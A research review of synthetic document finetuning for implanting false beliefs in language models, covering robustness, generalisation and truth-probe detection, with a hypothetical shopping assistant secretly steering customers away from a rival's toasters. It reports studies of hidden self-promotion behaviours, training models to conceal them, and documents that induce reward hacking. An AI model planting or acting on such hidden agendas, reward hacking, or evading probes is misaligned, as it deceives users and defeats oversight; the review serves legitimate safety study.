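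Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations. The beliefs may simply be robust to reasoning, or current models may not have learned to use reasoning to question what they already believe. The researchers think future training might teach models this skill, since it would improve their judgement, but it might also be a niche skill that helps with few tasks. The second explanation seems at least as likely as the first, because developers train reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming problems, where a model gains little by doubting well-known facts. The limit of 1,200 tokens is also very low for the models of late 2026, which can work on a hard problem for far longer without repeating themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence about them, though it is good evidence about Qwen3-32B.

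### Contrary evidence and web search

Detailed outside evidence changed the models' answers much more than doubt or argument did. Wang and colleagues put the full true account in the system prompt of their trained models. The models switched to the truth on MCQ Distinguish, but their scores on Open-Ended Belief and Context Comparison fell much less. Slocum and colleagues presented the true account in several ways, all of which changed the models' answers substantially. The system prompt had the least effect and a web page had the most. A user's message fell in between, and had more effect when the user sounded confident and authoritative.

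For the web test, the researchers placed the fine-tuned model in a simulated task in which it had already called a search tool and received the true account. Its belief in the implanted claims dropped substantially. They also ran the experiment in reverse, giving the original model a search result that contained the false account, and it often adopted the falsehood. The two shifts were about the same size for most classes of claim, so the first may reflect a general tendency to accept search results rather than a return of the model's old knowledge.

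On this test, implanted falsehoods resisted contrary evidence about as well as real knowledge did, and an authoritative page easily changed both. There was no sign that leftover knowledge helped the trained model return to the truth. If it had, we would expect the truth to correct the trained model more easily than a falsehood misled the original model, but the shifts were similar.

The test doesn't show whether a model that is confident of a false claim would look it up at all, because the researchers wrote the search into the model's response. The page was also a complete account of the truth, whereas real search results may be partial or contradictory, or may not cover the subject. A consumer magazine's ratings would probably correct the shopping assistant about the rival's whole range of toasters, at least for the rest of that conversation, but if nobody has written about this year's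 thermostat, a search would find nothing to correct the narrower claim. Wang and colleagues say they have not thoroughly tested what happens when a model repeatedly encounters contradictory information over a long deployment.

It is also unclear whether more capable models would be easier to correct. If larger Llama and Gemma models resist false statements in a prompt because they rely more on what is in their weights, a larger model with an implanted falsehood might also resist true corrections more often. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing the same contrary evidence to models of several sizes with implanted falsehoods.

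### Belief or pretence

All of these results are evidence of implanted belief only if a high score means the model has adopted the claim. An Alignment Forum post replicating part of Wang and colleagues' work challenges this assumption. Its author trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents asserting that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar, then compared it with the original model under various prompts. With the most successful prompt, which told it to pretend that the false fact was true, the original model scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' tests, higher than the fine-tuned model. Its score stayed at or near 100% when the author added a warning about false training or stated the true fact.

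The post considers the objection that telling a model to pretend and then testing its beliefs is like adding hormones to a pregnancy test sample, since the tests were never meant for that. The author accepts this as a fair defence of the tests when they are used to measure an ordinary model's beliefs. But researchers who use the same tests to refine a method of implanting beliefs might end up with a method that teaches the model to play along, and they would be unable to tell.

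As a remedy, the author proposed implanting beliefs that would be harmful to act on, hoping that a model trained to avoid harm would then stop pretending. The author tested the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, using questions from users who clearly intended to drink it undiluted. All methods scored poorly. The instruction to pretend did best, at 20%, and the author's main guess was that the fine-tuning had been too brief. A commenter experienced with SDF pointed out that the trained model had barely accepted the claim even on ordinary questions, perhaps because the documents contradicted themselves, and suggested using a claim that is harmless alone and dangerous only in combination with something else. The author also found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 would produce harmful answers in a scenario labelled as fiction, so training to avoid harm doesn't reliably stop a model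 from role-playing.

Slocum and colleagues later ran a more successful version of this test. They put models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, and compared SDF models with a model told to pretend. The pretending model dropped subtle and before-cutoff claims much more often than the SDF models. For those two classes, this is the best behavioural evidence that SDF does more than teach a role. Unlike the pretending model in the honey experiment, theirs also did badly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. This may be because they gave it a whole false universe context, while the post's author gave a single sentence, but neither study tested this.

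If the shopping assistant treats the rival's toasters as dangerous, its training to avoid harm would encourage it to warn customers. This kind of test would therefore not expose the belief unless the researchers built a case in which the warning itself caused harm.

### Further training

There is little evidence on whether an implanted belief survives further training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their SDF models on worked solutions to mathematics problems and found no fall in belief. They take this as a sign of genuine belief, reasoning that unrelated training shouldn't change what a model really believes.

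Further training on mathematics problems is a fairly easy test for an implanted belief to pass. In the toy model of gravity, where z is the log-odds of "cube" and p its probability, a document that says "square" lowers z by ηp, so the push towards the truth is strongest when the model is most sure of the falsehood. A document about something else doesn't change z at all. Mathematics problems can therefore remove the belief only by accidentally disturbing weights that both rely on. Continuing training on ordinary text that sometimes states the truth, such as physics textbooks, would be more informative, but neither founding study reports doing so.

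As a stricter test, Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether fine-tuning can teach a model to tell its implanted beliefs from its true ones. They have good reason to suggest this, because research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from models, has found that the supposedly removed information often stays in the weights and that a little further training can bring it back.

Post-training, the long process that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, would be a harder test of implanted beliefs than brief training on mathematics. In a comment on *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a researcher reports applying SDF to Nemotron 3 120B before supervised fine-tuning, which is one part of post-training. The model still acted on the implanted knowledge afterwards, and it was as capable as a model that had skipped SDF. This is encouraging for anyone who wants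 implanted beliefs to last, but the comment is informal and gives no figures.

*Shallow Beliefs* followed SDF with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and the outcome depended on what the documents taught. In one experiment, the documents linked reward hacking with particular ethical stances, a connection the model had not made before. Models that then learned to hack displayed those stances, so the new association had survived training and influenced its results. With the documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, the hacking models ended up more misaligned than models that had never seen them, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The study measured belief in the documents' message only before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the message faded or remained without having the intended effect. It also cites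 Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that the effects of training on alignment documents often did not survive post-training. Both results concern attitudes and conduct, which may behave differently from factual claims.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained an adapter for the pretrained model on the synthetic documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained assistant. With five false claims in Qwen3-14B, the combined model scored 82 out of 100 for belief, compared with 93 when they applied SDF directly to the assistant. The implanted beliefs are therefore largely compatible with the weights that post-training produces. But the two sets of weight changes were computed separately, so the beliefs were not present during post-training, which might have weakened them.

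In the same study, using SDF to instil hidden behaviours such as self-promotion in assistants also made them worse at telling real things from invented ones. Further training reduced this side effect but did not remove it. Before SDF, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. Afterwards it gave 53%. Models that had undergone SDF directly believed in made-up entities 30 to 46 percentage points more than models that had received the separately trained adapter. After a second stage of training, which taught the models to conceal their behaviour, the gap was still 10 to 35 points. The side effect was much smaller when the documents carried a marker like the one that Slocum and colleagues used.

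Researchers have studied persistence much more thoroughly for facts changed by weight editing than for beliefs implanted by fine-tuning. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training, and found that ordinary fine-tuning generally eroded the edits. In one of the worst cases, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit changes to Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50% after LoRA training on unrelated commonsense questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be because AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge by storing new facts in a way that later training can easily overwrite.

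Edited facts are probably a poor guide to how long beliefs implanted by SDF last. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts were less durable than knowledge from pretraining. It suggests this is because a model learns ordinary facts from many different phrasings and stores them across many layers, while an edit relies on a single phrasing or a few layers. Like pretraining, SDF uses thousands of varied documents and usually adjusts weights throughout the network. If the paper's explanation is right, SDF beliefs should last more like ordinary knowledge, though nobody has compared editing and SDF under the same later training.

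Cheng and colleagues also conclude that edits last better in larger models. If that held for SDF, it would count against the view that stronger world knowledge makes implanted beliefs harder to sustain. The paper's figures support the conclusion only weakly. On one of its two sets of facts, edits lost an average of 41% of their success rate in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 16% in GPT-J (6 billion), but 40% in Llama 2 (7 billion). The models also differ in many ways besides size. No published study compares how well beliefs implanted by SDF survive later training in small and large models.

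## Whether implanted beliefs carry into related beliefs, reasoning and action

An implanted belief can support a hidden agenda only if the model draws conclusions from it that are not in the training documents. Suppose the shopping assistant has learned that a rival's toasters are unsafe. To serve the agenda, it must also leave those toasters off a wedding list, or estimate a high insurance premium for a café that uses them. If it only repeated the safety claim when someone asked about toasters, it would steer few customers.

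More world knowledge could help or hinder the spread of an implanted belief. A model has to know something about insurance to connect a false belief about faulty toasters to premiums, so more knowledge could help a falsehood affect more of what the model believes and does. But it could also supply more facts that contradict the falsehood, or help the model treat it as an isolated exception.

### An oven, a kitchen and a budget

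Slocum and colleagues ran three tests of generality on the 450°F cake claim, which differ in how far the model has to reason from the claim. In Downstream Tasks, the model does a practical job that involves the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven, where it must choose between 350°F and 450°F for cakes. In Causal Implications, it answers a question about a consequence of the claim, such as one about bakery safety rules, where hotter ovens would call for stricter precautions against burns.

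In Fermi Estimates, the model roughly estimates a quantity it is unlikely to have memorised. Slocum and colleagues explain that to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, for example, it has to consider how heat affects the life of an oven. With invented figures, a bakery with ten ovens at $20,000 each would spend about $17,000 a year on replacements if each oven lasted twelve years, and about $22,000 if extra heat cut that to nine. The model needs to know something about ovens to work out the budget from the temperature, so this test depends on connected knowledge more than the others do.

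### How far the claims travelled

In the practical tasks, Llama 3.3 70B often used its implanted claims in every class except the egregious one. It also applied them in the causal questions and the estimates, which were less directly linked to the claims. Training explains only part of the scores for after-cutoff claims, because the untrained model already gave many answers that fitted those claims.

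Even an egregiously false claim could affect a model's distantly related beliefs. A model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. One possible link is the size of the planets' orbits. Astronomers find many of these planets when they pass in front of their stars. The chance that a planet's orbit is aligned for this is about R/a, where R is the star's radius and a is the planet's distance from the star. Astronomers use the law of gravity to calculate that distance from the length of the planet's year.

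Under Newton's law of gravity, a planet that circles a Sun-like star every 36.5 days orbits at 0.22 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and has a 2.2% chance of passing in front of its star as seen from Earth. Under an inverse-cube law that left the Earth's own orbit and year unchanged, those figures would be 0.32 and 1.5%. A model that reasoned its way to the second pair of figures would be combining one false law with much correct astronomy.

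One of the false claims was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios. Slocum and colleagues asked models to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology with finance. In the published answers, the SDF model cited the invented research and arrived at $66 million. A model given the claim in its prompt also cited the research but arrived at $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from a weight-edited model that didn't use the claim. Most of the gap comes from the SDF model's figure of 68 students per programme, compared with 20 and 25 in the other two answers. The totals are therefore poor evidence of what each model believed, and the judge, another language model, has to rely largely on the reasoning.

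Some of the tasks also contained strong hints. In the practical task for the Fibonacci claim, the model had to improve a trading program and was told that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. A model that uses the claim after such a hint might not think of it unprompted.

The scoring may exaggerate carry-over too, because Slocum and colleagues leave out answers that don't clearly favour either version. If 36 of 100 answers relied on the false claim, 4 on the truth and 60 on neither, the reported rate would be 90%, although the claim affected only 36% of answers. Sutradhar and Roger, who ran versions of the same tests on 25 false facts, kept every answer in the total, which better measures how often a belief influences a model's work.

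High scores on these tests don't prove that a belief is firmly held either, since prompted models scored about as well as SDF models but abandoned the belief much more easily when challenged.

### Neighbouring beliefs in two Llama models

A study on the forum LessWrong, the one whose truth probe measured more scepticism in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model than in the 3-billion one before training, also tested related beliefs. Its author fine-tuned both models on each of the three claims, about the 450°F cake, the new dwarf planet and arithmetic that varies by location. For each claim, the author tested 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true, the negations of those statements, and 20 unrelated controls. For the dwarf planet, one related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, and one control was that sloths can hold their breath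 longer than dolphins.

Probability theory gives a standard for how far a related belief should move. Let R be the implanted claim and B a related statement. If training changes the model's confidence in R but not how strongly R bears on B, then

change in P(B) = [P(B | R) − P(B | not R)] × change in P(R).

The expression in square brackets is the strength of the link between the two. It is zero for an unrelated statement, so a coherent model would move its related beliefs and leave the controls alone. The probe measured these average changes:

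| Claim | Model | Implanted claim | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450°F cake | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| 450°F cake | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic varies by location | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Arithmetic varies by location | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

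In the smaller model, the change spread to related statements for all three claims, but control beliefs moved too. In the larger model, control beliefs stayed mostly stable and less of the change spread. For the claim about the cake, the smaller model's figures imply a link of about 0.5 between the implanted belief and related beliefs. An equally strong link in the larger model would have raised its related beliefs by about 0.19, but they didn't rise at all.

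Neither model followed the formula. In the smaller one, the falsehood spread too indiscriminately, while in the larger one the cake claim seems to have stayed separate from other knowledge about baking. The evidence for this containment comes mostly from that one claim. Both models already rated the dwarf planet as probable before training, so there was little change to carry into related beliefs. With arithmetic, the related statements shifted more in the larger model than in the smaller one, but less in proportion to the change in the claim itself.

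The larger model did worse on another measure. The author also scored 40 simple statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China, and compared the average scores of the true and false ones. Training on the false claims narrowed the gap between the two by an average of 0.15 in the larger model and 0.08 in the smaller. Some of this narrowing may come from unfamiliar text rather than falsehood, because training the larger model on worked mathematics narrowed the gap by 0.13, while training it on ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged.

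Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF on just one false fact caused the confusion between real and invented things that Nutter and colleagues had reported, yet the models' scores on three general benchmarks barely changed. Implanting a falsehood can therefore affect logically unrelated beliefs, and ordinary capability tests may miss such effects.

The study found that related statements with extreme starting scores moved most. Taken at face value, this means that confidence in these beliefs did not protect them from change. The rank correlation between starting score and change was −0.67 for statements that the claim should make more likely and −0.39 for their negations.

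However, noise alone can produce such a correlation. If the scores before and after training were unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation between starting score and change would be about −0.7, because a statement that scores low by chance will usually score higher the next time. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the controls showed no such trend, but statements that start low also have more room to rise. The result also concerns statements related to an implanted claim, not the claim itself, so it is weak evidence against the finding that prior plausibility predicts which claims are implanted successfully.

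Two models and three claims, all from the egregious class, are too few to establish a trend with size. It is also unclear how much the implanted claims should have affected related beliefs. A new dwarf planet would hardly affect whether schools revise their science teaching, so a model that doesn't change that belief may be right. Llama 3.3 70B, nearly nine times the size of the larger of the two models, used the cake claim when it estimated a bakery's costs. This is some evidence against the idea that larger models are better at keeping implanted beliefs from affecting related ones, although it comes from written answers, not probes.

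### Claims that models recall but do not use

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) found little carry-over in models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to questions directly about those subjects, but did not change their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in downstream tasks.

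The same paper also trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions. The effect of this training was weaker on questions less closely related to the conversations, but it still appeared in a downstream task that measured gender bias. The paper concludes that training on stated preferences carries over to action more readily than training on facts presented in documents.

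The two kinds of training in that comparison differed in subject, in format and in whether they taught facts or opinions, and format alone might matter. *From Style to Facts*, a large study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that knowledge generalised much better from question-and-answer examples than from articles. But Slocum and colleagues implanted equally strong beliefs with documents and with chats, provided they trained the model on both sides of the conversation.

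The kind of fact may matter more than the format. Code for a smart oven has to set a temperature, so a model with a false belief about baking temperatures must either use that belief or contradict it. But a model can believe that doctors overdiagnose some diseases and still complete most medical tasks without using that belief. To act on it, the model would also need a view about how to respond to overdiagnosis, which the documents may not have supplied.

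Documents that describe a model's own conduct bear more directly on how it acts. In preliminary experiments reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, but never demonstrated it, could make a model reward hack more or less often. Li and colleagues found that documents can also affect what a model learns later. Two models that went through identical alignment training ended up with different values, depending on which written specification their earlier documents had discussed.

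A belief can also have no visible effect until something makes it relevant. In one *Shallow Beliefs* experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist answers, which judge an act by its results. The model became much more consequentialist only when it was trained on these documents and also learned to hack. It may have combined the belief about reward hackers with the fact that it had become one, but a simpler learned association could produce the same result.

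### Acceptance and salience

Apollo Research's models similarly could recall implanted information but often failed to act on it. The researchers attribute this to low salience, meaning that the model accepts the claim but nothing in the task cues the model to use it. The models used the information more when the training documents were closer to the subject of the task, which supports this explanation, because a model that had rejected the claim would be unlikely to use it more. The researchers also think it plausible that this is mainly a problem for smaller models, since larger models' representations of concepts depend less on wording. If they are right, more capable models would apply an implanted falsehood more widely.

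Acceptance and salience both affect how often a claim influences what a model does. Roughly,

share of tasks affected = s × a,

where s is how often the claim comes to mind when it is relevant, and a is how often the model relies on it once it has. With invented figures, a model that relies on a claim 90% of the time but thinks of it in only 20% of relevant tasks would act on it in 18% of them. A model that relies on it 30% of the time but nearly always thinks of it (s = 90%) would act on it in 27%. The second model is less convinced but more affected, so a test of direct belief could rank the two in the wrong order.

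Slocum and colleagues have evidence that the salience of an implanted subject doesn't depend on whether the model accepts the belief. They told fine-tuned models that they had recently learned something, described as either true or false, and asked what it was. The models named the implanted subject about equally often either way, so they seem to have named it because it was prominent, not because they regarded it as true or false.

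Salient beliefs are harder to hide. When the researchers asked models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted one, probably because the synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. Using fewer documents made the claim much less prominent but also weakened belief in it. A shopping assistant that thinks of unsafe toasters in every relevant conversation would serve the agenda better than one that seldom does, but would be easier to catch.

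### Action without acceptance

Wang and colleagues found the reverse of Apollo Research's problem. Their model sometimes acted on a false claim, even though it almost always rejected the claim when shown the true and false accounts together. The test prompted the model to compare the two accounts, whereas the task gave it a goal that the claim could help it reach and didn't remind it of the truth.

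Such behaviour can be rational. If p is the probability that a claim is true, b the benefit of acting on it if it is, and c the downside of acting, then acting is worthwhile whenever p × b > c. Someone who thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being true should still act on it if the benefit is more than 20 times the downside. The shopping assistant might doubt that the rival's toasters are dangerous and still warn customers, because a warning has no downside for it and a fire could kill someone.

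The model may instead have learned to associate a kind of situation with a kind of action, without estimating any probability. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by increasing the action's drawbacks. A model that is acting in case the claim is true should stop once the drawbacks are large enough, while one that is following an association might continue. Either way, a developer can't assume a claim is harmless just because the model rejects it when questioned.

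### Whether connected knowledge spreads or contains a falsehood

Related knowledge can spread an implanted falsehood or contain it, depending on which belief the model reasons from. A model trained to believe a baking temperature that is too high, and which knows that hotter ovens wear out sooner, can infer that bakeries have higher maintenance costs. It could also start from what bakeries actually spend and infer that the temperature must be wrong.

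Transcripts published by Sutradhar and Roger suggest that models tend to reason from the implanted claim. The models were trained to believe whatever claim appears in a slot in the prompt, which differs from ordinary SDF. In one transcript, the prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B the false claim that the Hubble telescope was launched in 1992, two years late because of the *Challenger* disaster. The model answered that no shuttle had flown between the disaster and the launch, although flights had resumed in 1988. In another, the prompt gave the same model the false claim that Microsoft was founded in Seattle in 1978. When asked about a Microsoft office in Albuquerque in 1975, the model called it an early operational location, then dated the company's first well-known program to 1978 instead of 1975. The model had learned facts that could have shown that the claim was false, but it reinterpreted or changed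 them to fit.

Better-connected knowledge seems more likely to spread a plausible falsehood than to contain it. Llama 3.3 70B, the best-informed of the Llama models in these experiments, used such claims in practical work and in distantly related estimates. The case for containment depends largely on how one 8-billion-parameter model handled one claim about cakes. When Apollo Research's models failed to use a claim, the researchers attributed this to the models not recalling it, rather than to other knowledge preventing its use. Egregious claims spread less reliably, as expected if more of their connections lead to contradictions.

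This conclusion is tentative, because nobody has published the three carry-over tests across a range of model sizes. Comparisons of belief rates across model sizes used only direct questions about the claims. The LessWrong study did test related beliefs, but it covered only two small models and included no practical tasks. If the conclusion holds, a better-informed shopping assistant that accepted a story about a faulty thermostat would apply it to more topics, such as fire insurance and what a nursery should keep in its kitchen. It would also steer customers away from the rival in conversations where a less informed assistant would not make the connection to toasters.

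## Whether the model still registers the claim as false internally

A model that uses an implanted false claim might still represent it as false in its activations. Its earlier knowledge would then have survived the fine-tuning and could affect its answers again, for instance after further training or in an unfamiliar situation. The comparisons of model sizes would have missed this because they measured only the models' answers. A larger model could state an implanted claim as readily as a smaller one while retaining more of its earlier knowledge internally.

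### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe for Llama 3.3 70B, Slocum and colleagues first made 200 true and false question-and-answer items from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. They ran the fine-tuned model on each item and recorded h, the long list of numbers that made up the activation at the last token in layer 35 of 80. Then they fitted a list of weights w and a constant c so that

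P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

was close to 1 for the true items and close to 0 for the false ones. The term w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight and adds up the results.

After checking that the probe also worked on other sets of simple statements, they applied it to the implanted claims. Each test question paired an implanted claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, with the original, that cakes bake at 350°F. They counted a success when the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original as false.

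By this measure, SDF succeeded with most claims and failed mainly with the most blatantly false ones. But the probe gave similar results for models given the false claim only in their system prompt, and those models abandoned it much more easily when challenged. A standard truth probe may therefore show what a model treats as true in its current context, which can differ from what it would revert to later.

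### A search for any difference

The standard probe shows only whether an implanted falsehood looks more like ordinary truths than like ordinary falsehoods. Something else in the activations might still distinguish it from true claims. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. For each of these 60 topics, they trained a new probe on the other 59, labelling the implanted falsehoods as false, and tested it on the one left out. An activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, which could be enough for a probe to memorise its training topics, so only its accuracy on unseen topics is good evidence.

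These adversarial probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all the after-cutoff ones and three of the five before-cutoff ones. The after-cutoff result is unsurprising, because the model had never learned what really happened and so had no knowledge that contradicted the false version.

The subtle claims are more informative. Llama 3.3 70B usually kept these beliefs when asked to find the error in them, yet the probes could identify such claims as false in the smaller model. If the larger model is similar, its knowledge of the atmosphere might affect how it represents the claim about Roman concrete in a way that ordinary questions don't reveal. That would give some support to the view that knowledge protects against implanted false beliefs. But the two results come from different models, one with a single implanted claim and the other with forty.

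### A difference need not mean disbelief

A model's activations might distinguish implanted claims because it learned them late, or from text with an unusual style, even if it doesn't register them as false. The 20 implanted true claims help to rule this out, since a probe that classified everything from synthetic documents as false would get them wrong. When Slocum and colleagues left the true claims out of the training, the probe detected before-cutoff falsehoods more easily, presumably because it could use signs of synthetic text. It still missed all the after-cutoff claims and some of the before-cutoff ones.

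The true claims don't rule out every such explanation. The researchers examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into often interpretable features. The probe used features for truth and falsehood, but also ones that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to what the researchers call "normalness". They suspect that it relied on the synthetic documents' frequent expressions of surprise. The hypothetical features could also mean that the model represents an implanted claim partly as an imagined case, which is neither belief nor disbelief.

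Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also leaves traces of that subject in a model's activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on random web text before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words they decoded from this difference included "Culinary". When they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations and asked for a joke, the model wrote something like a cake recipe.

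An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. SDF had produced 20 of the 33. The best agent without the results identified the subject for 39%, although it could send fifty prompts. Identifying the subject is easier than identifying the false claim, and the agent with the results gave a detailed and mostly correct account for only 30% of the models.

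These traces show what a model was trained on, but not whether it believes that content. They mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed the synthetic training text with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the same ratio that Slocum and colleagues use. In some models, this also weakened the implanted belief.

Slocum and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF could use such traces itself, noticing that a claim is associated with synthetic text and inferring that it may be false. Greater capability could then protect a model even against a claim that contradicts nothing else it knows. The probes show that the information is often present, but not that any model uses it.

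### Asserting a claim while representing it as false

Some kinds of training produce models that state a claim while representing it internally as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They tested it on false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled their probe so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones 1.

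| Training | Change in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training is a longer process that also teaches the model a written account of the character's outlook. The model in the last row was trained on bad medical advice, not to play a historical character. This training made it broadly misaligned, and the researchers tested it on other falsehoods. The columns in that row aren't fully comparable, because the change in probe score comes from statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them, while the other two figures cover a wider range of subjects.

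The models trained on in-character answers stayed in character on 98% of questions about their identity. But their probe scores hardly changed, and they usually withdrew the false statement when told that many experts disagreed, so they seem to have been playing a role. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test SDF, but in experiments by Slocum and colleagues, SDF models defended most of their implanted claims, and standard probes classified those claims as true. SDF therefore seems to do more than teach a model to play a role.

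The study also found that probe scores and behaviour can each mislead about whether a model registers a claim as false. The misaligned model firmly defended some kinds of falsehood even though its probe scores for them had barely changed. In the role-playing models, a statement's probe score predicted only weakly whether the model would defend it (r = 0.21). Training can also rotate the direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. After training on bad medical advice, the cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58, where 1 would mean no change. The researchers therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

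Knowledge that survives in this way may have side effects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models to assert false claims, and the models that still represented the truth more strongly, according to a truth probe, gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Across claims, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, though the 0.96 figure apparently leaves out a claim about Pluto that didn't fit the pattern.

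The measures also disagreed. Models trained on wrong answers still preferred the right ones in multiple-choice questions, but the probe became less able to tell right answers from wrong ones as the training answers became more wrong. It is unclear which measure shows what a model "really" believes, or whether an SDF model that retained the truth would also become misaligned.

### One model that accepts any claim

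Ordinary SDF requires a new round of training for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a tag in its prompt. They had a particular reason to look for signs of disbelief, because a model might go along with a claim in its prompt without believing it. Their training data included documents about false claims, as well as ordinary requests for which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant. They also included some true claims so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood.

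Training on 10,000 claims raised the model's belief rate on unseen claims from 0.09 to 0.86, and the rate grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training claims. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably raised the rate. After training on 4,000 claims, the rate was about 0.6 on claims from two public datasets and 0.76 on the researchers' own claims.

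In one test, a user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim. The original model still held the claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. A round of reinforcement learning raised the trained model's rate to 55% and brought the model level with ordinary SDF on some of the other tests.

But the reinforcement learning rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag in its answer or written reasoning, which is almost exactly how the researchers measured belief. They warn that training against their own measure makes the results harder to trust, because the model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. Such a measure can fail badly. In one early run, the model reached a belief rate of 100% while writing almost no reasoning, which left few places where it could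 have mentioned the tag.

### Words for "false" in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger therefore also looked for signs of disbelief in the model's activations, using a tool called a Jacobian lens. A model normally converts only its final layer's activations into words. The lens multiplies an activation from an earlier layer by a matrix that approximates how a small change in that activation would affect the final layer. The model's usual output step then turns the result into a ranked list of words. The researchers counted how many of the top ten words were on a list of 50 English and Chinese terms such as "wrong" and "mistaken".

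They took these readings just after the model had read the claim in the tag, and averaged them over the middle layers.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Listed words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False claims implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained on many tagged claims | True | 0.010 |
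| Trained on many tagged claims | False | 0.013 |

The SDF rows are strong evidence that an implanted claim can stop registering as false. The same models still produced words for "false" in response to other falsehoods, so training hadn't stopped the lens from working. The results also held when the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model.

A low count does not prove that the model believes a claim. None of the English terms means "hypothetical" or "pretend", so the count could be low even if the model represented the claim as imagined. Training on tagged claims also reduced the count for false statements placed in the prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model becoming less sensitive to falsehood in general.

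The readings also predicted poorly which claims would survive pressure. Before reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between how many words for "false" a claim produced and how often the model held that claim was 0.03. Afterwards it was −0.37, meaning that the model more often gave up claims with higher counts. This would be expected if retained knowledge helped the model return to the truth, but it appeared in only one of the two models.

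### Real and invented things

Ordinary SDF models also reacted less than the original model to falsehoods they hadn't been trained on (a count of 0.324 against 0.534). Learning to accept one false claim may have made them less likely to register others as false.

Another test by Sutradhar and Roger supports the same conclusion. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional. The score is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

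| Fictional things | Original model | Ordinary SDF | Trained on many tagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, such as Hogwarts | 0.992 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Invented for the test, such as the mineral orrenite | 0.938 | 0.620 | 0.842 |

The SDF scores are averages over 25 models, each trained on a single false claim. These models were as confident as before that real things were real. Their scores fell because they gave invented things an average probability of 34% of being real, compared with 0.8% in the original model.

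World knowledge seems to have protected the models here. Training data describes Hogwarts as fictional, whereas the only sign that orrenite is invented is that the name doesn't appear there. The protection isn't complete, since the training used by Nutter and colleagues led a model to rate the fictional Tyrell Corporation as more likely real than not. A model with more world knowledge would recognise more names and might be misled less often, but these scores come from a model with only 8 billion parameters.

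### Whether any current test can establish belief

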